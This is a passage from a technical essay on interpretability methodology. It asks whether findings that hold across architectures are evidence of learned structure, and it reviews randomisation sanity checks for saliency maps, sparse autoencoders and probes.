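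Interpretability seems to belong mostly on the observational side of this distinction. Researchers running a method on a trained network measure something that exists, and the result can surprise them. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* similarly distinguishes experimental results, which are themselves empirical evidence, from results derived from one more model, which only change our view of which conclusions follow from which assumptions. So generality across architectures can be evidence in a way that agreement between invented models can't.

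But Eronen adds the condition that the different ways of access should not share any problematic or unconfirmed assumptions, and the argument about architectures often fails to meet it. A researcher who applies one SAE design to five architectures is studying five specimens through the same way of access, so the results share the assumptions of that design.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has used a method to find something in a transformer and considers three explanations, with probabilities made up here for illustration. The finding may reflect learned structure (0.4), or it may be an artifact of the transformer architecture (0.3) or of the method or data (0.3).

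The researcher now tries the method on two further architectures. If the finding reflects learned structure, the chance of success on each is 0.8, which allows for networks that solve the task differently. If it is an artifact of the transformer architecture, the chance is only 0.1. If it is an artifact of the method or the data, the chance is 0.9, because the researcher is still using both. Given any one of these explanations, let the two attempts be independent. Both succeed. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of two successes gives

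- learned structure: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256
- artifact of one architecture: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003
- artifact of method or data: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243

These add up to 0.502, so the new probability of learned structure is 0.256/0.502, or about 0.51. The two successes have almost ruled out an artifact of one architecture, but most of the probability that explanation lost has gone to an artifact of method or data, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.48.

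Suppose the researcher had instead run a randomised control, applying the method to the same transformer with random weights, and found nothing. If the original finding reflects learned structure, the chance of finding nothing is 0.9, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. If the finding is an artifact of either kind, the chance is 0.1, because the architecture, method and data that could produce the artifact are unchanged. This test alone raises the probability of learned structure from 0.4 to 0.86. If it comes after the two successes, it raises the probability from 0.51 to 0.90.

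| Explanation | Prior | After two successes | After an empty control alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned structure | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Artifact of one architecture | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Artifact of method or data | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The control can also lower the probability of learned structure much further. If the method finds the same thing in the random network, that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.07.

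Successes after the first don't strengthen the case for learned structure. The first raises its probability to 0.52, but the second lowers it to 0.51. A third would lower it to 0.48, and after ten it would be 0.29. Once an artifact of one architecture has been ruled out, each further success is slightly more probable if the result is an artifact of the method or data (0.9) than if it reflects learned structure (0.8), so it counts slightly against learned structure.

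The product rule gives the wrong answer here. If the finding does not reflect learned structure, the two kinds of artifact are equally likely at the start, so the chance of one success is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.5. The likelihood ratio for one success is therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Squaring it gives 2.56, which would put the probability of learned structure at 0.63. The true ratio for two successes is 0.64/0.41, or about 1.56, which is lower than the ratio for one. Condition (iv) fails because "not learned structure" covers two kinds of artifact with very different chances of success. A first success makes the artifact of method or data much more likely than the other kind, which raises the chance of a second success from 0.5 to 0.82 even if the network has not learned the structure.

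### What would make generality count for more

The calculation depends most on the 0.9, the chance that an artifact of the method or the data carries over to a new architecture. If it were 0.8, the same as for learned structure, no number of successes could raise the probability of learned structure above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If it were 0.3, two successes would be enough to raise that probability to 0.90, which took both the successes and the control in the original example. A researcher can try to lower the chance that an artifact carries over by changing other things along with the architecture, for example by using different texts and a method with different assumptions. This makes the experiment more like Hacking's, but a failure becomes harder to interpret because more things could have caused it.

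Generality is also stronger evidence when the architecture is the main worry. With priors of 0.4 for learned structure, 0.5 for an artifact of one architecture and 0.1 for an artifact of the method or the data, two successes raise the probability of learned structure to 0.75. These priors might suit a method for which earlier tests have ruled out other problems, or a finding that looks like a by-product of attention.

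The result also depends on the 0.8 chance that a real finding reappears. If different architectures usually learn different mechanisms, that chance might be only 0.4. Two successes would then lower the probability of learned structure to about 0.21, because they would be more likely if the finding did not reflect learned structure.

The strength of the control also depends on the assumption that random weights change only what the network has learned. They may also change, for example, the typical size of its activations, and a method could find nothing for that reason alone. If an artifact of the method or the data had a 0.5 chance of disappearing in the control, instead of 0.1, finding nothing there would raise the probability of learned structure only to 0.67. A good control therefore keeps as much as possible the same apart from the training.

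The difference between the two tests fits a more general principle that the philosopher Jonah Schupbach has proposed. On his account, a new detection of a result adds support when it discriminates between the favoured explanation and a rival that earlier detections have not ruled out. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, illustrates this with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water. When Robert Brown saw it in pollen in 1827, one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Einstein later explained the motion by collisions with molecules. Seeing it in inorganic particles supported Einstein's explanation, because a sexual drive could not have moved them. Seeing it in the pollen of another plant would not have ruled out a sexual drive.

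In the worked example, testing the first new architecture is like testing the inorganic particles, because agreement there is strong evidence that the result is not an artifact of one architecture. Testing later architectures is more like testing further kinds of pollen, unless they differ in a way that bears on a remaining rival explanation. Harris doubts that Schupbach's account fits every use of robustness, and argues that it fails for a large class of arguments from agreement between models. The account still seems to work well for empirical cases like Brownian motion.

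Stegenga and Menon point out that scientists often cannot know whether their evidence meets the four conditions. Interpretability researchers have an unusual advantage because they can make a network that has learned nothing and count how often a method "succeeds" on it, whereas biologists could not obtain a bacterium that was certain to contain no organelles. By repeating this test for each architecture, researchers can replace some of the guessed probabilities with measured ones.

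Even with good probability estimates, Stegenga and Menon think that raising the probability of a hypothesis is far from justifying realism about it. A probability of 0.90 for learned structure would mean that the finding probably comes from something the network learned, but not that the method had described it in the only correct way.

### Agreement between methods and consistency of one method

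Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn these ideas into two criteria for explanations of neural networks. Explanatory robustness requires that different methods with the same goal agree. Explanation method robustness requires that a single method be consistent across related cases. They consider both necessary for trusting an explanation, and want researchers to check that each method is consistent before comparing it with others.

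Each criterion has two halves. For the consistency of one method, let X(f) be its explanation of a network f, let D measure how different two networks are, and let d measure how different two explanations are. Then, for suitable thresholds,

- if D(f, f′) < ε, then d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ
- if D(f, f′) > ε′, then d(X(f), X(f′)) > δ′

Explanations should be similar for similar networks and different for different ones. The same criterion applies to different inputs to one network. Because different cases may sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version of the second requirement, in which similar explanations of very different networks only have to be improbable.

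Researchers who cite generality as a good sign usually mean only agreement across networks. The requirement to tell different networks apart rules out methods that agree because they are insensitive to the differences. Saliency methods that give much the same picture for trained and untrained networks fail this requirement. Schuster and Boge also say that a saliency map should presumably explain a transformer and a convolutional network differently, which seems to contradict the idea that the same finding on both is a good sign.

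Whether a consistent method should explain two networks similarly depends on how one measures the difference between them. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the probabilities that the networks give to each possible output, and add that one may sometimes need to take the architecture into account. A transformer and a convolutional network that classify every photograph alike are nearly identical by the first measure, so a consistent method should explain them similarly. They may differ greatly by a measure that includes architecture, in which case a consistent method should explain them differently. Researchers who want to use generality as evidence should therefore say beforehand which parts of an explanation they expect to stay the same and which to change.

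Similarly, two methods should give the same explanation of the same network and different explanations of different networks. To compare explanations, one often has to translate them into a common form. SHAP, for example, gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output, and one can turn these shares into a heatmap to compare them with a saliency map. In some studies that Schuster and Boge cite, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. Comparing methods keeps the specimen fixed and varies the instrument, as in the kind of agreement Hacking described, so it can expose an artifact of one method, which a change of architecture usually can't. Agreement between methods can still be pseudorobust if they share an assumption.

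A method can also apply broadly without being consistent. Schuster and Boge report a comparison of many methods in which none fully met the requirement to explain similar cases similarly. Methods that use gradients did better than model-agnostic ones, which run on any architecture. Schuster and Boge leave open how often methods that meet both criteria give correct explanations, and propose testing this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

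## Saliency maps that look right on untrained networks

Several popular saliency methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found this on every architecture they tried in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are therefore a good test of the premise that artifacts seldom persist across architectures.

### How gradient methods work

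The plain gradient map records ∂S/∂x, the rate at which a class score S changes with each pixel value x, or the absolute value of that rate. A program computes it by running the network on the image and then applying the chain rule backwards from the score, layer by layer. The map is often speckled with noise, so researchers developed variants that give cleaner pictures. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the value of its pixel. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the pixel values. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image.

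Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks contain ReLUs, the steps that set negative values to zero. Ordinarily, the gradient R arriving from the layer above passes back through a ReLU only where the activation f was positive. Guided backpropagation also drops it wherever R itself is negative, so the layer below receives

R × 1[f > 0] × 1[R > 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The picture is much sharper, but it no longer shows the gradient of the score.

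Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids of activations, A¹, A² and so on. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the Z positions in the grid, adds the grids up and drops negative values:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The Grad-CAM map, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is a soft blob over part of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

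Researchers chose between these methods mostly by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that SmoothGrad's developers acknowledged this and explained that there was no correct map to compare with.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the weight test, they randomised the layers of a trained network and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They did this cumulatively, starting at the output layer and working down until the whole network was random, and also one layer at a time with the others left intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels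 should look different for it than for a network trained on the true labels.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, as well as a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no filters and connects every unit to every unit of the next layer. The researchers trained the two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and also used them for the label test. They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs. For the photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity: SSIM, which compares small patches, and another that compares the directions of edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on these measures.

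The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

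For gradient × input and integrated gradients, randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs, so the signed correlation fell almost at once to zero. But the unsigned correlation stayed high, and a photographed bird was still recognisable in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone looking at these maps could easily have taken them for explanations of a working network.

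For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network or training. Its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had also changed least in the tests.

### Why the edges survive

Some methods produce maps that look right on untrained networks because they multiply by the input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image, and an MNIST digit sits on a background of zeros, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the input's shape still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues likewise found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying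 by the input carries its patterns into the map and makes maps look similar whatever the weights.

Edges can appear without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network that slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

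∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ,  with k and l running from −1 to 1

A pixel's value in the map therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby filter results are positive. In an area of even brightness, all nine have the same sign, so every pixel gets the same value, either zero or the sum of the filter's weights. At an edge, some are positive and others negative, so the pixel gets a different value. New weights change these values, but the map still tends to change where the image's brightness does.

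This calculation doesn't explain why guided backpropagation did so much worse than the plain gradient, since both trace edges in the one-layer network. The difference may come from depth. In deep networks with ReLUs, the plain gradient behaves much like random noise, which would hide the edges. Guided backpropagation, by contrast, seems to partly reconstruct the input image even in networks with random weights, according to theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel that Adebayo and colleagues cite.

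### A failure that recurred on every architecture

Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed no change "across all architectures and datasets". For guided Grad-CAM, this must mean only the convolutional networks, because the method needs a convolutional layer and an MLP has none. Guided backpropagation failed on all the architectures. Someone who tried it on each network would have seen a plausible picture every time and, if they took generality as evidence, would have grown more confident in the method.

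The sample is small and not very varied. Three of the four architectures are convolutional, two of those belong to the Inception line, and none is a transformer. But the fourth, an MLP, is very different from a convolutional network, and moving to it did not expose the problem. The MLP result also rules out convolution as the sole cause.

The method and the kind of input stayed the same. A saliency map that mostly redraws a photograph of a bird will highlight the bird, as people expect a good explanation to do. A method that produces such maps will give plausible results on any network that takes images. In the earlier worked example, an artifact of the method or data had a 0.9 chance of carrying over to a new architecture, and for guided backpropagation that figure looks, if anything, too low.

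Changing the type of input might have been more revealing. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the tests on text classifiers, whose inputs have no visible outlines for a method to reproduce, and found that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly.

### The choice of task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the images used. A map that highlights the digit in an MNIST image is correct for a trained network, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then match even if the method depended on the weights. ImageNet photographs may have a similar effect because they usually show one centred object.

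Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In the third, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both objects for a random one. It passes this modified test, as does the plain gradient.

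The examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so it is too strong to call the method independent of the model. They give much less reason to trust its maps for ordinary photographs. If a method would produce the same map for a trained and an untrained network, the map is almost no evidence of whether the network has learned anything, even if it marks the right object. Yona and Greenfeld, who compared their example maps by eye, accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they doubt that randomisation can do more than rule out the worst methods. Chaszczewicz similarly takes a failed test as a sign that, for the method and task tested, the network's built-in tendencies are enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

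### Noise and skip connections

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found flaws in how the test measures change. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on SSIM, because two unrelated noisy maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as the plain gradient. They also covered the regions that each method rated most important, since covering the regions picked out by a good map should lower the network's score. By this measure guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test.

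Their other objection concerns networks that are only partly random. The lower layers still contain trained filters, and regions that activated those filters strongly will probably still dominate the output when the layers above are random. The skip connections in a ResNet add to this effect by copying activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should change little in that case, because the network has changed little.

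So a randomised control can depend on the architecture too. Binder and colleagues suggest subtracting what passes through the skip connections, but note that the test would no longer be universal with fixes tailored to one architecture. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank methods that pass.

These objections weaken the finer comparisons much more than the main 2018 result. A preference for noise could explain why the plain gradient scored so well, and surviving lower layers could explain why some maps changed slowly. Neither explains why guided backpropagation produced the same map of an X-ray when all the weights were random.

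Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version starts with the lowest layers and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. This narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for a small part of the differences. The other version randomises the whole network and asks whether the map becomes more complex:

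q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map for the trained network, ê is the map for the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, or how spread out they are. This avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel, but it assumes that a random network should give a more disordered map.

### Perturbation methods

When a commenter on Rumbelow's 2022 post raised the poor record of saliency maps, Rumbelow replied that the failures affected only some gradient methods, which are specific to the model, and that perturbation methods, such as covering patches of the input, do not have the same kind of problem. If that is right, the most general saliency methods are also the least prone to these failures.

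The reply is plausible, because a perturbation method has no backward pass in which the image could reappear. If covering the bird doesn't change the score, the map won't show a bird. Two studies of related methods support the reply. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), maps made by masking parts of the image grew less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations of 0.30 or less after randomisation for another mask-based method.

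A result from a vision transformer is less clear. RISE, a perturbation method, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each by the score the network gives the masked image. According to *qZACH-ViT* (2026), RISE maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity close to 1, although they agreed less on the ranking of patches and on which patches were most important. The high cosine looks like a failure but may mean little, because RISE maps are very diffuse, and two positive, nearly uniform maps have a cosine close to 1 whatever small differences they contain. In the same paper, another method's maps had a cosine of 0.96 even though their top tenth of patches overlapped no more than chance would predict.

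Perturbation methods have their own artifacts. A researcher must choose what replaces a covered patch, such as grey, a blur or the local average. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which presents one such method, calls the best choice an open question. Its method also can't detect two distant features that matter more in combination than separately.

Rumbelow's contrast between general and model-specific methods does not quite match the 2018 results, in which a method's breadth was a poor guide to whether its maps depended on training. The plain gradient, which works on any differentiable network, passed. Grad-CAM also passed, although it is narrower because it needs a grid of activations. Guided backpropagation failed because of how it changes the gradient.

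### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to object detectors, which are networks that find and label several objects in a picture. They applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed when they randomized the weights. All four methods scored 7, the maximum, on EfficientDet-D0, and all four scored 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1, because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern that persisted with random weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

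This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from 15 images scored by eye, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Faster R-CNN passes. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so there the method reduces to the plain gradient. Counting all three architectures as tests of guided backpropagation would therefore overstate its generality.

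### Vision transformers

Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them as tokens. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 photographs to compare 13 saliency methods on eight networks, including ResNet-50 and several recent transformers. One measure was how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object, which a random point would do about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM's rate was 98% on ResNet-50 and 93% on a standard vision transformer, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. The networks also differed in size, so architecture may not account for all of the variation.

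Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests but failed on a new architecture, EfficientViT, whereas guided backpropagation failed the tests but kept producing plausible pictures. Grad-CAM's failure shows that it relies on something EfficientViT lacks, probably activations that differ enough from one part of the image to another. This is no reason to reject its maps for ResNet-50. Changing the architecture reveals this kind of dependence, but it doesn't reveal that a method gets its picture from the photograph rather than the network.

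Measuring whether a map falls on the object can't expose such a method either. In a follow-up paper, *HiLRP*, an overlapping team (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed blob in the middle of the frame, drawn without using the image, scores almost perfectly on the box measure when objects are large and centred. They also examine layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the activations of each layer in turn so that the shares always add up to the score. On five recent transformers, an existing version of the method broke this rule. Its totals fell to zero or grew several times too large, but its maps still landed on the object.

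*HiLRP* offers a more general version. The team observed that these transformers differ mainly in how they arrange four kinds of operation, and wrote one rule for each kind, so that the shares add up on any network built from them. State space models would need a fifth rule. This generality is better founded than running a method on many architectures and inspecting the maps, because the proof covers each new arrangement of the four operations. But the proof only guarantees that the shares have the right total, and many different maps have that total.

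*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) redesigns the transformer so that its class score is a sum of separate contributions from the patches, which the map displays. This makes the map accurate by construction, but the redesigned network loses some performance, and the method works only on networks built this way.

Researchers still use randomisation tests, but with less confidence and in varying forms. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a convolutional network and treats the result as a complementary check, citing the test's known flaws. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Because the forms differ, passing results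 are hard to compare across papers. A pass after partial randomisation also does not establish what the map would show for a network that had learned nothing.

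## Sparse autoencoders and probes on networks with random weights

An SAE is easier to apply to a new architecture than most saliency methods because it needs only a network's activations. Researchers also judge SAEs mostly by numerical scores instead of by eye. Several common scores hardly changed when researchers gave SAEs the kind of randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps, even though numerical scores ought to make it easier to notice when a method would do just as well on an untrained network.

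### The objective and the scores

Training an SAE means minimising a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error between the activations h and the reconstruction ĥ. The second adds up the strengths of the latents, and a larger λ makes the SAE use fewer of them. The TopK version drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input.

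Two scores measure the reconstruction. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. Loss recovered measures how much worse the network predicts when it has to run on the reconstructions, compared with how much worse it predicts when zeros replace the activations. In the SAE that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied most closely, the reconstructions did 21% as much damage as the zeros, so the SAE recovered 79% of the loss.

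A third kind of score is supposed to measure whether the latents mean anything. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually writes their descriptions, then uses each description to predict where the latent is active in new passages. In the oldest version, called simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates at every token. In detection, it only picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 if the model is guessing.

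A high score means that the description predicts the latent's activity on the test passages, but the latent may not respond to everything the description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activate a latent, and checked whether the latent was active on them. Of 1,347 latents with scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. This flaw therefore affects a small minority of latents. A description can also be accurate but concern something the network never learned, which is a more serious problem for the argument about generality.

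### Pythia models with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, with 64 latents for every activation and 32 latents active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before the first step of training, which Pythia's developers had saved
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
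- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it occurred

In the noise control, the word "small" has a different embedding each time it appears, so the network has no way to recognise it.

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also generally closer between the trained and random networks than between either network and the control. Heap and colleagues found similar results when they trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and when they varied the number of latents for another. Loss recovered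 was uninformative for this comparison because a random network predicts so badly that replacing its activations makes no meaningful difference.

In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the scores did help distinguish trained networks from random ones, which scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the scores were least informative for the largest models, which had presumably learned the most. This may be related to the size of the SAEs, which also grew with the models. Heap and colleagues suggest that with more latents, each one can be more specific and therefore easier to describe.

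The noise control shows that the scoring method does not give high scores to everything. Unlike the control, the random networks had a consistent embedding for each token, and this seems to be enough for a good score. In a network whose weights and embeddings were all random, the strongest examples for one latent were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model described it as representing people or entities with authority. Another latent was active on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. A latent like this only has to detect one token's random embedding, which the network has passed along from its input.

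### Structure from the text or from the random layers

The sparse structure in a random network may come from the text or from the layers themselves. To test these explanations, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through an untrained two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

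They knew the true features of the inputs and confirmed that an SAE with suitable settings could recover them almost perfectly. The outputs had no known features to check against, so they measured how few latents an SAE needed to reach a given explained variance. Structured inputs could be described much more sparsely than noise inputs. This advantage mostly disappeared in the outputs, because the random network produced fairly sparse outputs from either kind of input. They also tried real word embeddings, which became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

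This is some evidence that the layers add sparsity, but it comes from two-layer networks, not transformers. Structure from either source could carry over to other architectures, so SAEs should score well on untrained networks of at least some other architectures, although Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia.

### Random parts in the SAE

Another way to test the scores is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered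 only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well even if it has found few of the features that produced it.

They also compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The first version had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random while the encoder learned. The second had a frozen encoder. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives average results for one type of SAE at layer 12. Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or the best five, can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language.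 Causal editing measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
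| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the fully trained ones. Their headline comparison takes the best handicapped version for each score, and no single version matches the fully trained SAEs on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing, though the differences were often small.

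The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. The researchers calculate that there is practically no chance that any of its latents could point exactly along a given feature. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by about 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a quite different direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could have put a good deal of real information into these latents. However, when the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

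The results from the completely frozen versions are harder to explain away. With random directions, a single latent still classified texts almost as well as in an ordinary SAE. The SAEs had over 70,000 latents, and the researchers point out that, among so many, some will align with almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

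### Two seeds, two sets of latents

If SAEs found the units that a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the SAEs' starting weights. Since latents come in no particular order, they used a matching algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with one in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

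SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable, with high-scoring descriptions, although shared latents scored higher on average.

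The older type of SAE, with an explicit penalty in its loss, agreed more across seeds than TopK did, and earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for small SAEs of this type on GPT-2. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an SAE's performance does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

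Sharing a random seed can also make SAEs agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Another team found that latents matched well between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the SAEs' developers that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and think the good match probably depends on this. That would fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that the directions in one of their SAEs were still close to their random starting points when the reconstruction had almost stopped improving. The same problem could arise for someone who trained SAEs on two architectures with activations of the same size and left the seed at its default.

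### Probes and a test against random networks

Probes have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether they correlated with the review being positive. They found several "significant" correlations, and a simple probe did better than guessing. They deliberately left out the standard correction for running many tests, which would probably remove the correlations. The correction would not help when a probe on a random network succeeds because the input already contains the information.

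For those cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. A researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

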